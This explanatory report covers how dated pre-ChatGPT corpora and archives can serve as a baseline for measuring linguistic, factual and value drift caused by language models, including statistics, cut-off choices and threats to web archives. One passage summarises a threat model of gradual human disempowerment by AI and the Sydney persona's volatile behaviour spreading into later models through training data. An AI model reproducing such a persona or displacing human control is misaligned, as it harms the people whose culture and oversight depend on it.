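# Human text from before generative AI as a baseline for detecting cultural drift caused by language models

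## Why researchers want a fixed record of human text

A baseline corpus is a fixed, dated collection of texts from before generative AI was widely used. Researchers compare later writing with it to find out whether language models are changing how people write, what they state as fact and which values they express. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and that writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022, and nobody can now assume that a person wrote a given web page.

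In 2024 that problem helped to end a well-known record of word use. Robyn Speer's wordfreq is a free software library that returns the frequency of a word in any of more than 40 languages. ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, a blog post about the library, recounts that its makers had wanted a package that could tell them whether one word is more common than another, had looked for one and had not found it. (A search for news of the politician John Kasich should give more weight to "Kasich" than to "John", and for that a program needs to know which of the two is rare.)

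The word counts in *wordfreq* come from Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit, plus a ready-made list for Chinese. In the library's documentation, Speer compares the way it combines them to the scoring of Olympic figure skating. For each word, the library drops the sources with the highest and lowest frequencies, averages the rest, and then rescales the whole list so that it adds up to 1. Because the extremes are dropped, a word that is popular only on Twitter does little to distort the result.

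In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubted that anybody knows reliably how people have used language after 2021. Some of wordfreq's counts had come from the open web, where generated pages now skewed them. Speer cited Philip Shapira's example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so heavily that the word's overall frequency had risen about tenfold. 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* gave this reason in its headline, but Speer had two others. Twitter, by then X, no longer offered its raw feed, and Reddit had begun to sell archives that it used to give away, so an update would have lacked both sources even with a perfect filter for machine text. Speer also no longer wanted to work in a field that generative AI had taken over, where people have good reason to distrust anyone who gathers text in bulk.

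The old figures are still free to download, but no later figures are expected from the same sources and counting method. The 2021 snapshot also includes older data. Its book counts come from a 2012 edition of Google Books data, some of its news from 2014, and some of its subtitles from 2018.

Even so, a frozen list like this can serve as a reference distribution, a record of how often each item occurs in the baseline. For example, in wordfreq's English list "cafe" occurs 12.3 times per million words and "café" 5.6 times. If usage hasn't changed, 10 million words of new English text should contain about 123 of the first and 56 of the second. Suppose researchers count 90 of each instead. The total is almost the same, but the accented spelling has risen from 31% of cases to half. Language models might be the cause, if they favour the accent, but so might a phone keyboard that inserts it automatically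 or a new style guide at a few large newspapers. A full reference distribution has an entry for every word, and researchers can draw up similar tables for features of style, factual claims or attitudes.

### The comparison with low-background steel

People who save old text often compare it with low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive material, such as cobalt-60, which ended up in the metal. These traces are tiny, but they matter in instruments that detect tiny amounts of radiation, so builders of such instruments sought out steel from before 1945, often from old ships. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) gives the example of the battleship USS Indiana, whose hull became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, for measuring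 radioactivity inside the human body.

Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, applied the idea to data in a post on December 5, 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, the programmer John Graham-Cumming built on it with a website, lowbackgroundsteel.ai, that points to material from before the spread of generated content. He wrote in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, that he wanted to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made".

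The comparison with old steel explains well why the date of a text matters, but it is a poor guide to how to use the text. Old steel adds almost no radiation of its own, so a physicist can treat it as close to a zero reading. Old text has no such zero, because vocabulary, spelling and belief were all changing before 2022 for reasons unrelated to chatbots. For example, "covid" went from practically unknown to everywhere within a few months in 2020.

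Researchers therefore have to treat old text as a starting point plus a trend. Suppose a word climbed steadily from 10 uses per million words in 2017 to 14 in 2021, one more each year. Left alone, it would have reached 18 by 2025. If a sample from 2025 shows 20, the word has risen by 6 since 2021, but only 2 of those 6 are more than the old trend would have produced. Drift means an excess of this sort, provided that it lasts: a lasting change in later text relative to what the baseline and its earlier trend would lead one to expect. (wordfreq has a single figure per word, so it could supply a level but no trend.)

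One participant in the Hacker News discussion called content from before AI the "one thing we can never make more of". No one can make more pre-nuclear steel either, but Pant points out that manufacturers make new steel clean enough for detectors, and Atwell's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes the old metal as one option among several. People also still write, but text whose author had certainly never read a chatbot's prose has become scarce. A novelist who refuses every AI tool still reads emails, news and reviews by people who use them.

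Pant also objects that radioactivity is a physical property an instrument can measure, whereas calling writing "contaminated" is a judgement, and whoever makes it should name the defect. This is perhaps the most useful objection for anyone designing a study.

### What might drift

One kind of cultural drift that language models may cause is homogenisation, a fall in the differences between texts or between authors. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects several experiments on it. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI-generated ideas led people to write stories that raters found more creative but that were also more alike. Researchers can detect this similarity only by comparing stories, so studies of homogenisation need whole collections of texts.

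Factual drift is a change in what texts state as fact that no change in the world or in the evidence explains. An anecdote in the Hacker News discussion illustrates how it could start. A participant asked several chatbots which productivity program for MS-DOS came with a built-in game of Connect Four. The answer is AutoSketch, a drawing program, and another reader backed this up by finding the game's instructions in a copy of the original disk. The chatbots gave a series of wrong answers, including Excel 95 from Microsoft's Copilot. If enough web pages repeated the Excel answer and writers copied it from them, the usual account of which program included the game would change, although the programs had not. The anecdote only concerns chatbot answers, and nobody in the discussion measured any change in published text.

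Value drift is a change in the moral, political or cultural attitudes that texts express. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model configured to favour one side of a debate. The model's slant shifted both the arguments people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Liapis and Panagopoulos note that most such experiments cover a single session or a limited group of participants. An effect seen in one session may fade within a week or add up across millions of users. To find out which, researchers have to compare text written outside experiments before and after the arrival of generative AI.

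### Replacement and adoption

If the comparison shows that a word has become more common, the cause could be replacement, in which machine-written text has taken the place of human text but people write as they did before. It could also be adoption, in which people have changed their own language or views after exposure to models.

Some invented numbers show why a word count cannot separate them. Say that a word occurs 10 times per million words in the baseline, that language models use it 190 times per million, and that a later sample shows 28. The overall frequency is a weighted average:

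overall frequency = machine share × machine frequency + human share × human frequency

| Scenario | Machine share of text | Human uses per million | Overall uses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 10% | 10 | 0.10 × 190 + 0.90 × 10 = 28 |
| Adoption only | 0% | 28 | 1.00 × 28 = 28 |
| Some of each | 5% | 19.5 | 0.05 × 190 + 0.95 × 19.5 ≈ 28 |

Adoption by only some writers can also raise the human average. If a fifth of writers now use the word 100 times per million and the rest stay at 10, the average is again 28.

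Even when the machine frequency is known, the equation has two unknowns (the machine share and the new human frequency), and the count supplies only one number. A researcher needs something more, such as a separate estimate of how much of the sample is machine-written, or a kind of language that machines are unlikely to have produced. Yakura and colleagues, whom Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, chose unscripted speech and found that words typical of language models had become more frequent there since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain by machine text replacing human text.

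Removing every machine-written page would eliminate the drift from replacement but not the drift from adoption. Replacement probably adds to adoption, since people read those pages.

### Why drift might matter

Drift can be an improvement, as it was in the board game Go. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how the quality of professional players' decisions, as scored by a program of superhuman strength, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then jumped after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Copying explains only part of the jump, because players also began to make moves unlike both earlier human play and AlphaGo's own. The finding relies on a dated record of games going back decades, which serves as a baseline corpus. Drift is far easier to detect in Go than in language because the earlier trend was nearly flat and game records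 name the players.

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that intelligent machines now affect all three processes by which culture evolves: variation (which ideas and forms exist), transmission (how they pass between people) and selection (which ones become common). Chatbots affect transmission most directly, since people learn from them much as they would from a teacher. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents this argument alongside the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are closer to the printing press or a market than to a mind, and that they return a lossy version of the texts they were trained on. Researchers need the original texts to find out what that version leaves out.

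People do not automatically adopt what machines produce. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) combined an experiment on people with a simulation, and found that strategies discovered by machines could last in human groups under certain conditions, including that people could learn the strategies, pass them on and recognise that they worked. A turn of phrase is easy to learn and pass on, but it is less clear whether people would recognise that it works.

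Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that ideas and practices have so far depended on human hosts, which limited the harm an idea could do, because an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it. They see AI as the first technology that could gradually replace human minds in every role in cultural evolution, which would allow ideas to flourish without benefiting people. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little actual harm.

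*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) singles out two scenarios for criticism, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, and argues that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Counting words or opinions could not confirm such a far-reaching forecast. The early stages are easier to study, because a baseline can reveal a shift in the attitudes that texts express away from the earlier trend.

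### Old text as training data

Much of the interest in saving old text has another purpose, training better models. Model collapse is the decline in quality and variety that can follow when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones, because rare words and unusual cases drop out more with each round. Pant describes experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which a small model degraded even when its training data still included a tenth of the original data. Pant also describes experiments in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this decline by adding generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data.

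Model collapse occurs when models are trained on text that models generated, but a baseline corpus is meant to detect changes that spread through people and institutions. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that this process requires no retraining. Even if every developer froze their models tomorrow, readers could keep picking up habits from them.

The two uses also require different things from an archive. Pant imagines a local newspaper that reports on April 8, 2019, that 300 people attended a council hearing, then corrects the figure to 30 the next day. A developer would want a model to learn the corrected figure. Someone studying factual drift needs both versions with their dates, because the mistake was part of what people could read on April 8.

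Researchers can also accept less machine text in a baseline than in a training set. A little may do no harm in a training set, but in a baseline it changes the figure against which they compare everything later. For example, human writers use the invented word from the table 10 times per million. If language models had produced just 1% of the baseline, the measured rate would be 11.8, and every later rise would look smaller than it was.

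## Choosing the cut-off date and the texts

An early enough cut-off date keeps text from language models out of the baseline, but it also excludes the most recent human writing. The obvious candidates are the dates of three OpenAI releases. GPT-2 came out in February 2019. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* that before then, language models could not write long coherent texts on their own, and people used them mainly inside other tools, such as translation programs. Developers could build products on GPT-3 from June 2020, and ChatGPT opened to the public on November 30, 2022.

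| Cut-off | Machine text it still admits | Human writing it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-2 (February 2019) | Machine translation, articles by bots, templated spam | The last three years and nine months before ChatGPT, including everything about Covid |
| Before GPT-3 (June 2020) | The same, plus GPT-2 output | The last two and a half years before ChatGPT, including most of the pandemic |
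| Before ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | The same, plus GPT-3 output | Only what people have written since ChatGPT |

Twenty months before ChatGPT, GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day through more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). At that rate, it would take roughly five weeks to match the length of C4, a well-known training set of 156 billion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) from the web. Most of this output probably never reached a public page, since the applications included search and chat. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of web pages with AI text near zero before 2022. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) classed 1.07% of 1.2 million news articles from January 2022 as synthetic, but a detector that wrongly flags one human article in a hundred would produce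 almost the same figure even if none were synthetic.

For published English, November 30, 2022 therefore seems late but defensible. Researchers who know the date of every text can also test the choice by running the comparison on texts up to that day, then again without anything written after early 2019. If the result barely changes, early GPT output is unlikely to explain it. Doshi and Li ran a similar check in *Writing in Symbiosis*. They grouped 2,100 users of the chat service Discord by how their writing had changed after ChatGPT's release, and 84% of the assignments stayed the same when they moved the boundary.

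### Machine text from before ChatGPT

None of these dates guarantees purely human text, because free machine translation has been available online since late 1997. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) looked for machine translation in 32 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, made between December 2017 and February 2020, by grouping sentences that were translations of one another. It found at least one translation in another language for 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French ones. These figures count originals as well as translations, so the machine-translated share is probably lower.

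The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. Translations of sentences that existed in only two languages scored 74.5 on an automatic measure of quality, against 68.3 for sentences that existed in eight or more. In the ten smallest languages of the collection, the average translated sentence belonged to a group of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large part of the whole web in the smaller languages. (One figure from the study, 57.1%, is easy to misread. It is the share of translated sentences that exist in three or more languages, and says nothing about the share of the web.)

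This material seems to have been translated mostly from English rather than into it. When the researchers looked up 100 English sentences that existed in many languages, most came from low-effort articles, such as tips for new boat owners, and showed no sign of having been translated. But English web text does include machine-translated patents. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the largest single source of C4, a corpus from an April 2019 crawl, was Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents into English by machine. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, but the machine-translated share may be smaller because some applicants supply their own translations.

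Programs have been writing Wikipedia articles for years too. Sverker Johansson's Lsjbot, which fills templates from databases and uses no language model, had already created 2.7 million articles by 2014, mostly about living things and places. Such programs created nearly all of the 6.1 million articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and only about 245 people actively edit it. A corpus of "human" Cebuano taken from Wikipedia would consist mostly of text from Johansson's templates, whatever the cut-off date.

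Spam is harder to quantify. Spammers used templates. They also "spun" articles by having a program replace words with synonyms so that a copy would pass as new. Kane, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, describe a long arms race between social media spam bots and the programs that detect them.

An earlier cut-off does little about any of this, so researchers have to deal with it when they select texts. Milička and colleagues left all translated works out of their Czech material, for example. Machine text does limited harm if its share and style stay the same, because it then affects the baseline and the later sample equally. But machine translation has improved a great deal, so its traces in text from 2016 differ from those in text from 2026, and a researcher who ignored this would count the difference as drift.

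### Different dates for different kinds of text

Language models reached some languages and registers later than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in February 2023 AI text was only 0.6 percentage points more common on English pages than on pages without English. By August 2026, they put it at 32.8% for English pages and 17.0% for the others. AI text had reached 7.0% on .com addresses by early 2024, but only 2.1% on .edu and 2.5% on .gov. It also appeared late in Korean abstracts. Someone who studies government pages might therefore accept text from 2023 and gain a year of recent language.

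Including that extra year is safer in a study of replacement than in a study of adoption, because the estimates cover only pages that a model wrote or edited and miss any phrases that officials have picked up from chatbots. A study of adoption therefore needs the earlier date even where machine text is rare. A comparison between registers also needs it, because otherwise one register's baseline would include habits that the other's excludes.

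Kane and colleagues suggest sorting sources by how much editing they receive. They consider professional journalism and books from large publishers relatively safe, and self-published books and social media risky. Book collections can contain both kinds. 404 Media's *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage* reports that searching Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock ChatGPT phrase, turned up dozens of books.

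### How many years a baseline needs

To measure drift, researchers extend the old trend to the year of the later sample, and a short baseline makes that projection very uncertain. If they fit a straight line to yearly frequencies, the uncertainty of the line in a later year *t* is:

standard error = s × √(1/n + (t − m)² / S)

Here *s* is the typical scatter of the yearly figures around the line, *n* is the number of years, *m* is the midpoint of the baseline period, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between each baseline year and *m*. For a word whose yearly figures scatter by 1 use per million, the formula gives these values for 2025:

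| Baseline years | Standard error in 2025, uses per million |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 3.6 |
| 2017–2021 | 1.9 |
| 2012–2021 | 1.0 |
| 2009–2018 | 1.3 |

Ten years of text ending before GPT-2 give a better projection than five years ending in 2021, provided the trend is linear. This is a good reason to choose the earliest cut-off whenever older text is plentiful.

Trends in word use are most likely to depart from a straight line during the Covid years. Suppose a word stood at 10 uses per million in 2019, rose to 15 in 2020 and 20 in 2021, and was back at 10 by 2024. A straight line fitted to the first three years predicts 35 for 2024, so researchers would report a shortfall of 25 even though the word had only returned to normal. Data from 2010 onwards would show that 10 was the usual level. Doshi and Li's baseline begins in January 2021, so it contains no ordinary year.

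The pandemic may also have changed more than the words people use to discuss it. BE21 is a corpus of a million words of British English published in 2021. Its compiler, Paul Baker, lists the ten words that most distinguish BE21 from a matching 2006 corpus in *A new addition to the Brown Family*, a post for CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. "COVID", "pandemic" and "lockdown" come first, but "I" and "my" are also among the ten. With only two dates, we cannot tell whether lockdowns made writing more personal or British English was already becoming more personal. In *A year to remember?*, Baker (2023) also used matching corpora from 1931, 1961 and 1991, and looked for grammatical categories that had risen or fallen steadily in frequency across all five corpora or the latest three.

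A single crawl of the web does not replace such a series, even though it contains old pages. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded a million addresses from C4, which was built from the April 2019 crawl, as a rough guide to when the pages were written. They estimated that 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older material. The crawl therefore mixes at least a decade of writing and includes only pages that were still online that month. To measure change over time from it, researchers need the date of each text.

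### Balanced corpora and large crawls

BE21 belongs to the Brown family, named after the corpus of American English that began it in the 1960s. Each corpus in the family contains about 500 samples of roughly 2,000 words from the same 15 registers, such as news, fiction and academic writing. Because they share this design, a difference between two of them is unlikely to come from one containing more novels. Milička and colleagues chose BE21 as their human text for comparison with models, and thought it "likely purely human-authored". They also describe it as a corpus from before 2021, but its texts date from that year, when GPT-3 was already in commercial use.

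Baker needed about ten working days to build the balanced corpus of 2006 and three times as long for BE21, because more magazines had moved behind paywalls and academic teams had become so international that it was hard to find all-British ones. Each corpus is also small, at about a million words. That is enough to study very common features, such as the choice between "should not" and "shouldn't", but a word that occurs five times per million would appear only about five times.

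Large crawls contain enough text, but nobody chose their contents to be representative. Half the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues could locate were hosted in the United States, and India hosted only 3.4% as many as the US. Filters then cut the English part of the crawl from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. They dropped any page with fewer than five sentences or with a word from a list of obscenities, and the list removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and about LGBTQ+ people. If a later sample were filtered less strictly, such text would seem to have become more common since 2019.

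The mix of pages also changes even when the filters stay the same. Visokay and colleagues found that between January 2019 and August 2026, the share of pages in Common Crawl with 300 or more words rose from 49.1% to 54.3%, and the share only in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%.

A sensible compromise is to borrow the fixed list of registers from the Brown family and fill each one from a large archive. The registers need to be fairly narrow. The Corpus of Historical American English keeps fiction at about half of every decade, but in Koplenig (2016), *Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora*, the 1810s still look different from later decades. Plays made up about a tenth of the texts from the 1810s, so words such as "Enter", "Exit" and "SCENE" were unusually common.

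### What went wrong with Google Books

The best-known warning about corpus composition concerns the Google Books Ngram data, which give the yearly frequency of words and short phrases in millions of scanned books. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, compared the vocabulary of different decades and found that scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. "Figure" with a capital, as in a caption, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Opening and closing parentheses contributed most to the change in the English data between the 1950s and the 1980s.

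Suppose, for example, that scientific books always use "data" 200 times per million words and other books always use it 20 times. If science grows from 10% to 30% of the collection, the word's overall frequency rises from 0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 20 = 38 per million to 0.30 × 200 + 0.70 × 20 = 74. Use of the word seems to have nearly doubled, although neither group uses it more often. Researchers can correct this error by weighting the later rates by the original 10% and 90%, but only if they know which books are scientific.

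Pechenick and colleagues think that the same shift undermines the claim that society was forgetting its past more quickly. Earlier researchers had inferred this from the way mentions of any given year, such as 1950, faded faster as the century went on. But scientific papers contain many dates in their citations, and they mostly cite recent work. In the 2012 fiction data, mentions of recent years did not climb in the same way. Pechenick and colleagues recommend using only that fiction set for English, since even the set labelled as fiction in the 2009 release contained medical literature.

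Koplenig found signs of the same growth in technical vocabulary in French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the American data, however, part of the evidence for more science was a change in spelling conventions, since earlier books often had "Fig." and "per cent" where later ones had "Figure" and "percent".

For copyright reasons, the public data do not list the books they draw on. Koplenig (2017) examined the consequences in *The Impact of Lacking Metadata for the Measurement of Cultural and Linguistic Change*. The team that released the data had used them to measure censorship in Nazi Germany by tracking names in German books. Koplenig's analysis indicates that a disproportionate share of the German books from the war years were published in Switzerland, so it is unclear whether the drops in how often names appeared reflect censorship at all.

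A more recent dispute concerns attitudes. *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (Bollen et al., 2021) reported that phrases typical of distorted thinking had become more common in books than during either world war. *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributed this to the changing mix of books. Bollen and colleagues replied that a growing share of fiction was unlikely to explain the result. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter without a list of the books' titles. Anyone building a baseline can avoid such arguments by recording the register, publisher, place and author of each text from the start.

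### How many words are enough

The size of a baseline depends on the rarest thing that researchers want to count. If a word's occurrences are independent of one another, the count varies by chance by about its own square root, so the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the count *k*, is 1.96/√k. For a margin of 10%:

k = (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 384 occurrences

A word that occurs 5 times per million words needs 384 / 5 ≈ 77 million words of text to reach 384 occurrences. In a corpus the size of BE21, it would be expected to appear only 5 times, and an estimate from that count is almost useless because its margin of error is nearly 90%.

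Comparing two periods takes more text, because both counts vary. With 77 million words from each period, the margin of error on the ratio between the two frequencies is about 14%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 154 million words from each.

Words also cluster. A writer who mentions a virus once will probably mention it again, so ten mentions in one article carry less information than ten in separate articles. In BE21, "COVID" occurs 446 times. Scattered at random, those occurrences would have landed in about 295 of the 500 samples, but they appear in only 114. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For samples of equal length, it is the variance of the count per sample divided by the mean count:

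words needed = design effect × (1.96 / margin)² / frequency

The design effect for "COVID" would be about 3 even in the mildest case, where each of the 114 samples contained the same number of mentions. A word that clusters as much and occurs 5 times per million would require a corpus of about 230 million words instead of 77 million.

Clustering can extend across several books by the same author. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. Google Books counts each book once, however few people read it, and Pechenick and colleagues found that "Lanny" was more frequent than "Hitler" in its fiction data for most of the Second World War. Researchers who treat each novel as independent would still underestimate the uncertainty, so they should treat everything by one author as a single cluster or limit how much any author contributes.

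These margins cover only random sampling error. The formulas assume random sampling from a known population, and Koplenig points out that nobody has a list of everything people have written in a language. A few hundred million more words from Swiss publishers would have narrowed the margin for wartime German without making the sample more representative of books in Germany.

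## The archives that already exist and the threats to them

Anyone who builds a baseline now depends on what others saved from the web before generative AI. The largest store is the Wayback Machine, run by a nonprofit library called the Internet Archive, where anyone can look up old copies of web pages. It has saved more than a trillion pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Common Crawl, the source of C4, is smaller but much easier to analyse, because researchers can download it in bulk.

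| Holding | Contents and dates | Size | Languages | Access | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Web pages since 1996 | Over 1 trillion pages | Very many | Free to view page by page, with limits on bulk downloading | Factual drift, since it often has several dated versions of a page |
| Common Crawl | Web pages since 2008 | 339 billion captures | Over 100, with English the largest | Free bulk download | Word use, style and attitudes |
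| Wikipedia dumps from 2022 | Encyclopedia articles; the full dumps include earlier revisions | About 6.6 million articles in English | Over 300 | Free to download and share | Factual drift |
| PubMed | Records of biomedical papers, many with abstracts | Over 37 million records | Mostly English | Free bulk download | Word use and style in science |
| arXiv | Scientific preprints since 1991 | Over 2 million papers | Almost all English | Free to read, but many licences forbid republishing | Word use and style in science |
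| Project Gutenberg | Books, mostly out of copyright in the US | Over 75,000 books | Mostly English | Free to download | Long-term change in style |
| HathiTrust | Scanned library books and journals | Over 18 million volumes | Over 400 | Full text where copyright allows, word counts for most volumes | Long-term trends in word use |
| Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) | Fiction, magazines, news and other prose, 1820s–2010s | 475 million words | American English | Free online search, paid download | Long-term trends in words and grammar |
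| National web archives | Pages from one country, in Denmark since 2005 and under UK legal deposit since 2013 | Billions of files in the larger ones | National languages | Often only in reading rooms or with a permit | Drift in languages other than English |
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault | Public code and its documentation, February 2020 | 21 terabytes | Programming languages, with comments mostly in English | Reels of film in a mine on Svalbard | Recovering code and comments if other copies are lost |
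| wordfreq | Word frequencies up to 2021 | Tables only, no texts | Over 40 | Free to download | Word use |

National libraries build their web archives under legal deposit, which requires publishers to give the library a copy of whatever they publish. The Common Crawl figure comes from Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) and counts captures, each a copy of one page at one moment. Successive crawls only partly overlap. Of the 2.20 billion pages in the latest one, 767.9 million came from addresses the crawler had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

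COHA can supply a long trend, but it stops in the 2010s. The NOW corpus, from the same website, covers online news from 2010 onwards. It holds 20.4 billion words and grows by 8 to 10 million a day, according to *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, which also tests whether chatbots could replace such collections. In the test, GPT-4o and Gemini had to classify words as rising or falling in frequency in the news between 2010 and 2024, without looking anything up. Both classified all eight rising words correctly, but GPT-4o identified only two of the eight falling words and Gemini only one, perhaps because the models were trained on more text from later years and did not correct for it. Newer models may do better, but checking their answers would still require the corpus.

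Graham-Cumming's lowbackgroundsteel.ai links to collections such as a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, Project Gutenberg and the Arctic Code Vault. Unlike the holdings in the table, it stores no texts itself, so it could not replace a collection that closed.

Web archives are also awkward to use because they store pages as WARC files, a format that preserves exactly what the crawler received. *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback* (Johnston, 2026) teaches historians to search these files on their own computers with a free program. Common Crawl's *Introducing warc2zip* presents a tool that converts them into ordinary zip files. Without this tool, a linguist who wanted only the pages in Swahili would first have to learn the format and a programming library.

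### What the archives barely cover

Nearly all of this is text that somebody chose to publish. Speech is scarce because people have to record and transcribe it. The TV Corpus, which is related to COHA, contains 325 million words of very informal language from the 1950s to the 2010s, but scriptwriters wrote much of it. The spoken part of the British National Corpus 2014, the best-known collection of recent British conversation, has about 11.5 million words. A word that occurs 5 times per million would appear in it about 58 times, which gives a margin of error of 26% even before allowing for clustering.

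Public archives of private messages are even scarcer. Email and messaging companies hold enormous amounts of text from before 2022, but outsiders cannot read it. One exception is a set of about half a million emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator published after the company collapsed. These emails are more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of how people wrote to each other in 2021.

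Researchers have lost much of the access they once had to social media. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. In August 2025, Reddit restricted archiving as well. *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025) quotes a report in The Verge that the Wayback Machine would still be able to save Reddit's homepage but no longer its comments, profiles or individual posts.

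The big crawls contain much less text in most other languages than in English, and machine translation produced a large part of the text in the languages with the least. For Danish or Estonian, a national web archive may therefore be a better source than Common Crawl, although researchers may need permission to use it.

### Vanishing pages and blocked crawlers

The Internet Archive cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study, which found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Archive's Wayback Machine has saved a trillion pages but evidently still has large gaps. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that it had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample. Pew drew that sample from Common Crawl, so at least one archive had crawled the missing pages.

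Publishers are now deliberately adding to the gaps. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request, but archives generally respect it. By April 2026, at least 241 news organisations in nine countries had restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers. Most belonged to the American chain USA Today Co., formerly Gannett. In May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported restrictions by other chains, including McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. The two counts cover different sets of outlets, so the difference between them does not measure growth. European media are also among the outlets restricting access, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

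The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead of paying for them. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks* (2026) calls this fear unfounded, and Deck has said that no publisher could point to direct evidence that this had happened. "Unfounded" seems too strong, since Reddit says it caught AI companies doing this. The Archive answers that it limits and monitors automated access.

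In September 2026 Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, said that waves of automated requests had forced it to add protections that sometimes shut out real people. Sakis (2026) points out in *Wayback Machine 429* that the server counts requests by internet address, so someone on a VPN or a company network can be locked out because of other users' requests.

Some publishers have moved from blocking named crawlers to blocking all crawlers except those they approve. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones did so in May 2026 for The Wall Street Journal and its other consumer news sites. The Journal's list of exceptions has more than 60 entries, including three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the parent company worth over $250 million. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers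 have such a rule so far. The rule is a particular problem for academics because a new research crawler is blocked until someone negotiates an exception.

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill in the US Congress, could make independent collection harder everywhere. It would require anyone who uses automated tools to visit websites to disclose who they are and why they are collecting the information. In *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) accept that newsrooms have a legitimate grievance about AI companies, but argue that the bill would also hamper preservation, journalism and research. It may affect large archives less than individual investigators, since Common Crawl already identifies its crawler by name.

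Lawsuits also threaten archives, because damages could bankrupt a nonprofit. The Internet Archive lost a case over its lending of scanned books in 2024, and had to withdraw more than 500,000 titles. In 2025 it settled with record companies that had sued over its copies of old 78 rpm records. Neither case was about the Wayback Machine. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have also sued the browser and search company Brave, which they call a "dealer" in scraped news, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. That suit isn't about the Wayback Machine either, but it indicates that publishers are prepared to pursue those who pass text on to AI developers, as well as the developers.

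### Removals after the fact

Blocking a crawler leaves old copies in place, but a removal request can change the baseline by removing copies saved as far back as 2019. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, the Wayback Machine now shows a notice that the Des Moines Register's address "has been excluded". The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Volunteers try to track such cases in Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*.

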